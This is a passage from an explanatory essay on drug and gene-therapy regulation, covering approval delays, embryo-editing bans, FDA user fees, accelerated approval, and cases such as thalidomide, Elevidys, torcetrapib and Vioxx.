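|---|---|---|---|
| Gendicine | Head and neck cancer | China, 2003 | Not approved in the US or EU |
| Glybera | Rare disorder of fat processing | EU, 2012 | Not approved in the US |
| Strimvelis | ADA deficiency | EU, 2016 | Not approved in the US |
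| Kymriah | Leukemia | US, August 2017 | EU, 2018 |
| Luxturna | Inherited blindness | US, December 2017 | EU, 2018 |
| Zolgensma | Spinal muscular atrophy | US, 2019 | EU, 2020 |

China was 14 years ahead of the United States with Gendicine, but it approved the drug on evidence that tumors shrank, without proof that patients lived longer. Doctors in other countries never adopted it. Glybera's maker sold it to only one patient before withdrawing it in 2017. Strimvelis is the best example of a real American lag. The last three treatments in the table have helped far more people, and all of them reached Americans first.

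This comparison can rule out a large delay that affected only the United States, but not one that affected every country. Researchers everywhere used the same vectors and read the same bad news, and many relied on American investors, so a hold in Philadelphia could have slowed work in Milan. Similarly, the leukemias in Paris stopped trials in America.

### Baby KJ and Elevidys

Two treatments from 2025 show what can happen when the gate for gene therapy is loose.

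KJ Muldoon, born in Philadelphia in August 2024, had a disease closely related to Gelsinger's that also lets ammonia build up in the blood. About half of babies with the severe form die early. Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed a gene editor to correct the single wrong letter in his DNA, and the FDA approved its use in one week. KJ received the first of three doses in February 2025, about six months after the work began. He could then eat more protein with less medicine, and he went home in June, though his doctors have not called him cured.

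A conventional trial was impossible because the editor fitted only KJ's mutation. He was also a very sick baby who stood to gain from the treatment, the kind of patient the Pennsylvania team had decided against in the 1990s. His doctors began with a very low dose. They delivered the editor in tiny droplets of fat instead of a virus, which let them repeat the treatment.

In November 2025 Prasad and Makary, the FDA officials behind the single-trial proposal, outlined the "plausible mechanism pathway," a route to approval for treatments like this. A company would have to show that its product corrects the known cause of a disease and that several patients in a row have done better than is usual for that disease. FDA would expect the company to keep collecting evidence after approval. The agency published draft guidance in February 2026. The pathway suits diseases that follow a predictable course,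 because a few clear recoveries are then unlikely to be luck. It is riskier where patients vary a lot or the benefit is small. KJ's recovery doesn't show how often such treatments will fail.

Elevidys is Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. In 2023 the FDA approved it for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk, because it made their muscles produce a shortened version of the missing protein. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's gene therapy division, overruled reviewers who doubted the protein would help. Later that year a controlled trial failed to show a significant gain on its main measure of movement. In 2024 Marks overruled the staff again and extended approval to older boys, including those who could no longer walk.

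Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure in 2025 after taking Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and Sarepta agreed after refusing for a few days. Within a week, the agency let shipments resume for boys who could walk, after concluding that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the drug. In November it withdrew approval for boys who could not walk and added its strongest warning about liver damage.

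European regulators refused to recommend Elevidys the same July because they didn't think the evidence showed that it worked. If it does slow the disease in younger boys, Europe's refusal is depriving them of years of movement. The refusal looks right for boys who could not walk, because they were older and heavier and so received more of the virus, and no controlled trial had shown that Elevidys helped them. The pause in shipments did little harm by comparison, since boys who could walk waited only about a week.

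### Bans on editing embryos

The treatments described so far change only the patient, but a child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. According to *Making sense of it all*, the consent form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research" and parents did not learn that washing the sperm can prevent infection, although He's team had washed it. The editing therefore exposed the girls to risks for very little benefit. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

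China's guidelines already prohibited what He Jiankui did. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since late 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it renews the ban through the annual budget. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited the practice and none that explicitly allowed it.

In May 2025 three professional and industry groups for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Several American start-ups were moving toward embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could be safe, Manhattan Genomics said it wanted to prevent inherited disease, and Bootstrap Bio considered working in Honduras. By late 2026 governments had not agreed on an international moratorium, so national laws still governed what these companies could do.

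The bans on embryo editing have probably harmed few people so far. Editing can damage an embryo's chromosomes or change only some of its cells. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can also avoid passing it on by testing several embryos and choosing a healthy one, and only a few can't produce a healthy embryo at all.

But the American ban also still stops the FDA from considering a technique that has already helped families. Some diseases come from faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry their own DNA and pass from mother to child. Doctors can move the parents' DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. In a 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan warned that bans written to stop genetic engineering could block this too, although it does not alter the genes in the cell's nucleus. Britain legalized the technique in 2015 under individual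 licenses, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight healthy babies.

### How the pauses ended

| Pause | What could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An assessment of the risks or a way to contain them | Ended after seven months |
| Retrovirus trials, US, 2003 | FDA review of each trial | X-SCID trials could resume for children without other options |
| Elevidys shipments, 2025 | A finding on which boys were at risk | Resumed within a week for boys who could walk |
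| Federal money for research on in vitro fertilization (IVF), 1980 | Approval by a board that no longer existed | Lasted until 1993 |
| Edited embryos, US, 2015 | A change of mind in Congress | Renewed every year |

The IVF pause began by accident. Federal rules required an ethics board to approve any IVF research that the government paid for. In 1980 the board lost its budget to a new bioethics commission, and no later administration replaced the board. Researchers continued to work on IVF in private clinics. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1988 that the government had little influence over how these clinics treated embryos or patients.

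Embryo editing has a similar problem. The best way to find out whether it is safe is to edit embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. But since 1996 Congress has barred NIH from paying for research that destroys embryos, so American scientists need private money to do it. A ten-year moratorium would set a date to reconsider the question, but if nobody paid for the research, regulators would know little more in 2035 than in 2025.

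The pauses that had clear conditions for ending were shorter, though those conditions may not be the reason. Scientists could test whether bacteria survived outside the laboratory or whether a virus caused leukemia, but no experiment can settle an embryo's moral status. People who object to embryo editing in principle would want to renew a moratorium even if the technique proved safe.

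## Did drug approval rules delay useful medicines?

Drug approval rules did delay useful medicines. From the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, many useful drugs reached Americans a year or more after they reached the British, partly because FDA review was slow. The FDA now usually decides faster than European regulators, and most new drugs reach Americans first. But trials take longer than in the 1970s, and their length affects which drugs companies choose to develop.

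### Trials, applications and review

A drug can arrive late because its trials take years, because the company applies in other countries first, or because the regulator is slow to decide. Critics often add these delays together and call the total "regulatory delay".

In *Rx* (1979), the pharmacologist William Wardell distinguished the time drugs spent in trials from the time they spent under review. For drugs that the FDA approved in 1976, companies had typically spent about six years testing them in people, and the agency had then taken another two and a half years to decide, although the law gave it six months.

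Wardell also listed how many countries got a drug before the United States did. The United States was the 106th country to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole and the 51st to approve rifampin, for tuberculosis. Even indomethacin, which an American company had developed, went on sale in 14 other countries first. These rankings reflect both slow review and companies' decisions about where to apply, since a company that expects a difficult U.S. review will apply elsewhere first. The rankings also include small countries that probably did little review of their own.

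The FDA could hold up research before a trial began. In 1969 the company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin prevented further heart attacks. An FDA reviewer demanded more animal studies and all the world's literature on aspirin, and the agency threatened to close down Squibb's other trials if the company went ahead, so Squibb gave up. Five years later the government started a $16 million trial to answer the same question. Wardell, writing before the results came out, thought the delay might prove very harmful, but the trial found no fall in deaths. Researchers established the benefit only in the 1980s, by pooling several trials, so Squibb's study alone would probably not have settled the matter in 1970.

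### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Sam Peltzman's 1973 study compared the number of new drugs after the 1962 law with the number he expected without it. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, his model assumed that companies do more research when the market is bigger, and that this research leads to new drugs about two years later. The model fitted the years before 1962 well. For the years afterwards, it predicted 41 drugs a year with new active ingredients, but companies introduced about 16.

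Peltzman estimated that the rules cost consumers $350–450 million a year and put the benefit at $100 million. He compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on every prescription, in a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist. Milton Friedman publicized the findings in *Newsweek*, and by the time of Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), they had become a standard argument against the FDA.

The weak point in Peltzman's argument is that he attributes the whole decline in new drugs to the law. The decline began some months before the law took effect, and it also happened in other countries. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors everywhere. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Chemists may also have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, and better safety tests made research more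 expensive whether or not a regulator required them.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain to separate these causes. Britain had thalidomide, the same science and a strong drug industry, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the threefold fall came from causes that both countries shared, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two. The team's statistical models similarly estimated that regulation raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

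This estimate is more believable than Peltzman's result, though it rests on only two countries. It may be too low, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States.

FDA officials replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Commissioner Schmidt said in 1974 that the flow of truly significant drugs had been steady for 22 years. Sales figures count against this. The new drugs of 1957–61 had captured 20% of the prescription market by the end of that period, while those of 1967–71 captured 5.5%. If the law had removed only drugs that few doctors wanted, the average market share of each new drug should have risen, but it fell slightly. However, sales are a poor measure of medical benefit, since useless medicines have often sold well.

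### Drugs that Britain had first

Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the drugs introduced in the two countries between 1962 and 1971. Wardell could therefore name the missing drugs, whereas Peltzman had to estimate which ones were missing.

| Drugs introduced, 1962–71 | Number | Average lead or time on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 years |
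| Both countries, United States first | 25 | 2.4 years |
| Both countries, same year | 14 | – |
| Britain only | 77 | 3.3 years by the end of 1971 |
| United States only | 21 | 3.2 years by the end of 1971 |

The 82 drugs that both countries got reached Britain about nine months earlier on average. The larger difference was in the drugs that Americans could not buy at all. Some of these mattered, such as cromolyn sodium, which prevents asthma attacks and arrived in the United States five years late. Others were near-copies of existing drugs, although a near-copy can still help a patient who tolerates the original badly.

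Some of the death counts based on these comparisons are wrong. Econlib reports that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, came five years late. But that figure was an estimate of all accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills in those five years. Judging by how widely doctors in New Zealand prescribed nitrazepam, earlier approval might have prevented about a third of them, or roughly 1,200.

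The lag lasted well beyond the 1970s. *The drug lag*, a later comparison covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of the study's last decade. The lag was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and under a year for drugs against infections.

### An estimate of deaths from slow review

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, tried to estimate how many deaths drug review caused by delaying new medicines. For each disease whose death rate had fallen between 1950 and 1977, he asked medical experts how much of the fall was due to new drugs. He calculated that if all this progress had come one year later, 37,000 to 76,000 more Americans would have died per decade. Important drugs spent 8 to 19 months in review, so he estimated that delays from review led to 21,000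 to 120,000 deaths a decade. He compared this with the 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries that stricter rules had prevented.

Gieringer sensibly left out the time companies spent on trials. But his method assumes that every month of review delays all later benefits by a month, and the history of blood-pressure drugs suggests otherwise. Through their effect on high blood pressure and stroke, these drugs account for roughly four-fifths or more of the lives in his estimate after 1960. Many of these drugs had been on sale since the 1950s, but around 1960 only 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control. The share reached 45% or more after a public education campaign in the 1970s.

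Doctors were therefore much slower to use the drugs than the FDA was to approve them. Gieringer acknowledged this. He also acknowledged that most of the drugs behind his figures were approved before 1962, when reviews were short. The true harm from delay was probably near the bottom of his range or below it.

### Beta-blockers and their three dates

Critics of the FDA most often cite beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. They disagree about when Americans got them. Pandolfi describes a three-year lag behind Britain and Econlib a nine-year lag behind Europe, while The Patriot Post (2011), a conservative website, calls a drug approved in 1981 the first of its kind. Each has picked a different event:

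| US date | What the FDA did | Critics' claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–68 | Let propranolol onto the market, mainly for irregular heartbeat | About 30,000 deaths (Pandolfi) |
| 1976 | Approved propranolol for high blood pressure | 10,000 lives a year (Econlib) |
| 1981 | Approved timolol to prevent second heart attacks | Up to 100,000 deaths (The Patriot Post) |

The figure of 10,000 lives a year comes from Wardell, who estimated in 1979 that another beta-blocker, practolol, would save that many Americans if doctors used it as well as possible after heart attacks. By then Britain had largely withdrawn practolol because it damaged some patients' eyes and bowels. Pandolfi's 30,000 appears to be Wardell's figure multiplied by the three years between British and American approval of propranolol. But in the mid-1960s no doctor knew that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks, so British patients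 were not getting this benefit either.

The first large trial to show that a beta blocker reduced deaths after a heart attack came from Norway in April 1981. Among 1,884 patients who had survived a heart attack, 98 of those on timolol died, compared with 152 on a placebo. The FDA approved timolol for this use in November, and officials expected it to save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer applied that annual figure to the seven months between the trial and the approval, and estimated that the delay led to 4,000 to 5,800 deaths.

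Even that estimate is somewhat high, because American doctors could already prescribe propranolol, a similar drug, although many hesitated to use it for a purpose the FDA had not approved. Seven months is also slightly less than the FDA now allows itself to review an urgent new drug, including the initial check of the application.

Gieringer also gave a higher estimate of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, counting from 1974, when smaller studies first pointed to a benefit. The FDA deserves some blame for those years because it temporarily halted American tests of newer beta-blockers over tumors in mice, and this may have slowed research. But researchers could still have tested propranolol, and the US government didn't begin a large trial of it until 1978. Most of the seven-year delay occurred because nobody had yet done the decisive study.

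The clearest delay was in approving propranolol for chest pain and high blood pressure. British doctors were using it for both before the FDA approved it for chest pain in 1973 and for blood pressure later. American patients suffered unnecessary pain, and some probably had strokes the drug could have prevented, but no reliable count of those harmed exists.

The benefit expected in 1981 no longer applies, because heart attack treatment has improved. Harvard Health's *The many roles of beta blockers* describes a 2024 trial in 5,020 heart attack patients without serious heart damage, in which beta blockers gave no overall benefit. *Phased-out heart drug turns out to save lives* (Hildebrandt, 2025) reports that later trials found some patients still benefit.

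### What happened when companies paid for faster review

The best test of whether slow review did harm came in 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) and drug companies began paying the FDA to review their applications. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in the first year and about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. The agency had to spend the money on drug review and hired about 600 more staff.

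In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. By 1997 it was to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve. A later agreement cut the standard deadline to ten months. The FDA could still refuse a drug or ask for more evidence, as long as it answered in time. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so the agency has a strong reason to meet its targets.

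The median approval time for standard new drug applications fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the GAO. The deadlines did not change the legal standard of evidence, so economists can study the effect of faster review without a large change in the amount of testing. This natural experiment is imperfect because review times had begun to fall before the law.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales to estimate the value of earlier access. They found a gain of $14–31 billion, which they equated to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also counted at most 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They deliberately overestimated this loss by assuming that faster review was to blame for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

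The estimated gain is uncertain. Nobody observed the extra years of life, and the figures match the dollar gain divided by $100,000 per life-year. That dollar gain includes $7–11 billion that went to drug companies, and counting only the consumers' share leaves 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. The estimate also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. In a companion paper, Philipson and Sun valued the safety loss at $5.6–16.6 billion, which implies a value of up to about $300,000 per life-year. At that value, the full gain, including the companies' share, falls to 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, a range that includes the worst-case loss.

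Faster review still probably did more good than harm, because the true loss must have been well below 56,000. Some researchers have linked the deadlines to later safety problems, but much of the time the FDA saved had protected nobody, because applications had been waiting for someone to read them.

### AIDS patients and shorter trials

User fees shortened the review but not the trials. In the 1980s, people with AIDS wanted shorter trials as well, because many would die before an ordinary trial ended.

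The FDA could already move quickly for a drug with a dramatic effect. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the AIDS drug AZT after 19 of 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of 145 on AZT. The agency approved it in March 1987, less than four months after the company applied. ACT UP, the activist group that later surrounded the FDA's headquarters, held its first protest the same week.

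Activists then helped win several changes. The 1988 rules for life-threatening diseases let the FDA approve drugs after phase 2 trials. A "parallel track" gave unapproved drugs to patients who could not join a trial, and more than 20,000 people got the drug didanosine this way. In 1992 the agency created accelerated approval, which relies on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that doctors expect to predict real benefit. For AIDS drugs, this was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Companies had to confirm the benefit in later trials.

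The change helped patients get protease inhibitors, a new class of HIV drugs, sooner. The FDA approved one of them, indinavir, in 42 days in 1996. American AIDS deaths fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 1997, largely because patients took these drugs in combination with older ones. If the drugs had spent an extra two years in review, as many drugs did in the 1980s, perhaps 50,000 more people would have died, though early access would have reduced that number.

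Surrogate endpoints such as CD4 counts could also mislead. In Concorde, a large European trial reported in 1993, AZT raised CD4 counts in people without symptoms but did not help them live longer. The next year an activist organization, the Treatment Action Group, asked the FDA to require a larger trial before approving saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor. The group feared that patients would have many drugs and no idea which ones worked. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 on limited evidence.

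### Why companies test late-stage cancer drugs

Long trials can also stop companies from developing a drug at all. A company usually patents a drug before testing it in people, and the patent lasts 20 years. If a trial uses up most of those years, the company has little time to sell the drug without competition.

Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams looked for this effect in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). They described a trial in advanced prostate cancer that took three years and one in early prostate cancer that took 18, because patients with early disease live much longer. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers registered about 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread and about 6,000 for cancers that had not. Only about 500 trials tried to prevent cancer.

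The economists compared blood cancers with other cancers that had similar survival times. The FDA has long accepted blood and bone-marrow measurements as evidence that a drug for blood cancers works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Companies did more research on blood cancers, and patients' survival improved more. In a passage quoted by EconLog, the economists estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for survival results in other cancers. They call this estimate "rough at best", and their range of values corresponds to a loss of between 70,000 and 1.7 million years.

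EconLog's David Henderson blames the FDA, since it decides which endpoints to accept. But the estimate assumes that other cancers have surrogate endpoints as reliable as those for blood cancers, and finding them would take long studies. No single company wants to pay for such studies, because its competitors would benefit too. For heart disease, the government paid for the Framingham study, which followed people for decades and identified blood pressure and cholesterol as warning signs. Companies could then win approval for heart drugs without waiting to see whether patients had heart attacks.

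Accepting weak surrogates would not solve the problem either. In the discussion of the EconLog post, Stuart Buck cited a count in which 74% of the cancer drugs approved over a decade had relied on surrogates, mostly without proof that patients lived longer. He also cited Vinay Prasad, later an FDA official, who argued that a preventive drug needs stronger evidence than a drug for the dying because healthy people have more to lose. Drug approval rules discourage research on early cancer, but so do patents and biology, and nobody has worked out how much of the 890,000 is due to each.

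### Who gets new drugs first now

The FDA no longer lags behind Europe. A study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that, for drugs approved from 2011 to 2015, the median review took 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European Medicines Agency. In more recent years the FDA has typically taken between eight months and a year, and Europe about 14 months. Europeans often wait longer while national health systems negotiate prices. Of the 50 new drugs that the FDA's main drug center approved in 2024, 34 reached the United States before any other country.

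Some exceptions remain. In 2013, students at Princeton caught a strain of meningitis for which a vaccine was licensed in Europe but not in the United States. The manufacturer had not yet applied for FDA approval, and the FDA let the university import the vaccine. Sunscreen is a better example of regulatory delay. The FDA treats sunscreen ingredients as drugs, and it did not propose allowing bemotrizinol until December 2025, after Europeans had used it for about 25 years.

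Review itself can be faster still. In 2020 the FDA authorized Pfizer's Covid vaccine three weeks after the company applied, even though the trial had more than 40,000 participants. The agency had seen much of the data before the application. Casey Mulligan, in *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), calculated that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

American review therefore delays drugs only in comparison with an instant decision, and by about a year at most for a typical drug approved on its first attempt. Trials take much longer. In 1976 a drug spent about six years in trials and two and a half in review. The average is now about nine years in trials and just over one in review, although the two sets of figures come from different samples. Some of the added trial time comes from FDA requirements, and some comes from slow recruitment and companies' choice of diseases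 in which a treatment's effect takes years to show.

In June 2025 the FDA said it would give selected companies vouchers for a decision within one or two months. For a drug that has already spent nine years in trials, this would shorten the total time in trials and review by less than a tenth.

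## What does drug approval protect patients from?

Drug approval mostly protects patients from drugs that don't work, and occasionally from one that would have killed thousands of people. When experts reviewed the drugs sold in the United States before 1962, they found that about a third had not been shown to work for anything. About half of the drugs that enter late-stage trials today fail, and a few of those make patients worse. Nobody has a reliable total for the lives saved, because it depends on how many people would have taken the failed drugs.

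### Thalidomide's toll

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide between 1957 and 1962, damaging eyes, ears, hearts and kidneys as well as limbs, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*.

The number of Americans harmed by thalidomide is still disputed. In August 1962 the FDA reported that doctors had given the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 patients, 624 of them pregnant. It eventually counted 17 affected babies, about half of them harmed by thalidomide from abroad. But more than a third of the doctors it interviewed had never followed up with the patients they gave the drug to. In Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, the writer Jennifer Vanderbes says she has found about 100 living American survivors. Weingartner (2026) reported in *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* that most of them can't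 prove what their mothers took, and that they are still asking the government to recognize them.

A rough comparison with West Germany suggests how much harm Frances Kelsey prevented by refusing to approve thalidomide. West Germany had about 5,000 affected births in the four years the drug was sold there, and the United States had more than three times as many people. Merrell had hoped to start selling it in March 1961, about nine months before the German warning. At West Germany's average rate per person, nine months of American sales would have led to about 3,000 more affected babies. The true figure could be very different, because nobody knows how widely American doctors would have prescribed the drug. Kelsey was able to block it because of the 1938 safety rule.

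### The drugs already on sale in 1962

The 1962 law also applied to older drugs. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to judge the effectiveness of more than 3,400 products that the agency had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study* describes how 180 specialists, in thirty panels, ruled separately on each use that a company claimed for its drug. Companies had made more than 16,000 of these claims.

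By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use, according to an FDA letter quoted in Karst (2016), *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. The remaining 35% had failed on every claim or were awaiting a decision. The failure rate for individual claims was probably higher, because a product with five claimed uses passed if it was found effective for one of them.

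This is the best available evidence of what companies sell when nobody makes them prove efficacy, but it is weaker evidence that patients were harmed. Time's *Clearing Out Old Medicines* reported that experts faulted most of the big companies' condemned products, especially pills that combined several drugs, as ineffective rather than dangerous. An ineffective pill wastes money, and it harms the patient if it replaces a treatment that works. Some of the condemned drugs may also have worked. For several kinds of heart drug, the experts could not find a single well-designed controlled trial, so they had no good evidence to judge them by.

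At least one popular product, Upjohn's Panalba, was dangerous. It combined two antibiotics, and the Academy's reviewers called it hazardous. When the FDA moved to take it off the market, Upjohn sued to keep selling it, as Mintz (1969) reported in *Science*, but lost in 1970.

The review was slow and made mistakes. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on one group of hormone pills in May 2026, 64 years after the law passed. A few cases remain open, and companies may keep selling those drugs in the meantime. The decongestant phenylephrine passed even though only a few of the 14 studies of the oral form had shown any benefit. It stayed on sale another 50 years, according to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*.

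### Drugs that fail late

Delaying a drug for a year of testing causes deaths only if the drug turns out to work, and most don't. Even in phase 3, the FDA puts the success rate at only 25–30%, though it is 58% in the industry data that Sinn uses. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that roughly half of the drugs that enter late-stage development fail, mainly because they are unsafe or ineffective. Cancer drugs fail more often than others.

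Doctors usually can't tell beforehand which treatments will fail. The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and devices that had promising results in phase 2 trials but failed in phase 3. Fourteen proved ineffective, one had an unexpected safety problem, and seven had both problems.

Pfizer's torcetrapib is the most alarming case. In phase 2 it raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, and the only hint of trouble was a small rise in some patients' blood pressure. Pfizer then began a trial in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, giving the drug to half of them. The trial stopped three years early. Those taking torcetrapib had 25% more heart attacks, strokes and similar events than the others, and 58% more of them died.

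In the published results, after about 18 months, 93 people on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 in the comparison group, or roughly three extra deaths a year for every 1,000 people taking it. Pfizer planned to combine the drug with Lipitor, its cholesterol pill, which millions of Americans took. If cholesterol levels had been enough to win approval, as they had been for Lipitor and similar drugs, about 3,000 more people would have died each year for every million who switched.

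Researchers misjudged torcetrapib because they measured cholesterol instead of heart attacks. But phase 2 trials can mislead even when they measure outcomes patients care about. In a trial of 399 people with bleeding in the brain, a clotting protein called factor VIIa reduced deaths and disability. In a second trial of nearly 850 patients, about 20% died whether or not they got the protein, and dangerous clots were more common among those who did.

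The CoStar stent, a drug-coated tube that holds a heart artery open, shows what can happen to patients in countries with looser approval standards. European regulators approved it after a small study, and doctors there used it widely. The FDA required a large trial first. Within eight months, 11% of the American patients who got a CoStar had a heart attack, a renarrowed artery or a cardiac death, compared with 6.9% of those who got a rival stent. For every 1,000 Europeans who received a CoStar instead of the rival, about 40 probably had such a problem as a result. A fair account of delay would include both CoStar, where delay protected American patients, and Wardell's list of drugs that Britain had first.

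The trial results are sound, but the FDA chose these 22 cases to make a point, and it says they can't be used to calculate success rates. BioPharma Dive noted that the report came out while several critics of the agency's standards were rumored candidates to lead it.

Cases like torcetrapib also count against the popular compromise of approving some drugs once they have been shown to be safe and testing whether they work later. Andrew von Eschenbach, a former FDA commissioner, proposed this in 2012 (Gaffney 2012, *Former FDA Commissioner*). It would not have stopped torcetrapib, which looked safe until thousands of people had taken it for a year or more. A trial big enough to reveal such a danger is usually big enough to test efficacy too, so dropping the efficacy requirement would save less time than it seems to. The compromise might still suit a drug for a disease that kills quickly, where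 patients have little to lose.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA has loosened its requirements several times, which gives some idea of what the stricter ones were preventing. The review deadlines that came with company fees in 1992 saved a lot of time, but they may also have rushed some decisions.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later by their makers or to get a boxed warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers, and one of its officials pointed out that most approvals come at or just before the deadline anyway, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

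Carpenter then admitted to having missed four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions:

| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Serious trouble, first version | Serious trouble, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Just before a deadline (88 drugs in the corrected data) | 14% | 15% |
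| At other times (226 drugs in the corrected data) | 3% | 5% |

The corrected gap comes from only about two dozen troubled drugs, so a few disputed warnings can change it noticeably. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a larger analysis by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, disagreed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they corrected what they considered errors in the data, adjusted for other differences between the drugs, and found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

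Downing, Shah and colleagues, who were not part of this dispute, later found the same pattern in newer drugs. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), they followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the rest.

The pattern is therefore probably real, but the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers can settle easy applications early, while those that raise concerns take all the available time. Downing and his colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as others, the opposite of what we would expect if speed were the danger.

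### Vioxx and other late discoveries

Of the 222 drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, 71 had a safety event after approval, typically about four years later. Most were new warnings, and companies withdrew only three of the drugs for safety reasons. Late discoveries are unsurprising because most pivotal trials enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on the study.

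A single bad approval can harm many people if the drug is popular. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month priority review. Merck marketed it as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000 a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients found that those on Vioxx had four to five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen must protect the heart. The FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002, and Merck kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when a trial against a placebo found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

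The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Sinn gives an estimate of 38,000 to 55,000 deaths, which would be consistent with Graham's if about four in ten of those cases were fatal. Both estimates depend on applying a measured increase in risk to everyone who took the drug. Some patients would otherwise have taken painkillers such as diclofenac, which also strain the heart, so the net harm was probably smaller.

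Gieringer estimated that stricter rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries a decade. That looks too low, because even half of Sinn's figure would be about 19,000 to 28,000 deaths from one drug. If stricter rules stop even one such drug every 20 years, they prevent more harm than Gieringer estimated.

The FDA did approve Vioxx, though. The warning came less than a year later, and most of the harm occurred while Merck and the FDA argued about what it meant. A larger trial before approval would probably have caught the problem, and the delay would have hurt few people because patients had other painkillers. Faster action in 2000 would have prevented most of the harm without delaying approval.

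### Cancer drugs approved early

Accelerated approval, which the FDA created for AIDS drugs, is now mainly a route for cancer drugs that shrink tumors or delay their growth.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. For their original use, 33 later received full approval, companies withdrew 11, and eight were still pending. The FDA took safety action on 36 of the 52, mostly by adding warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons.

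Full approval doesn't always mean patients live longer or feel better, because the FDA sometimes accepts another measure of tumor growth as confirmation. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. The FDA had converted 63% of them to full approval, but confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43% of the 46.

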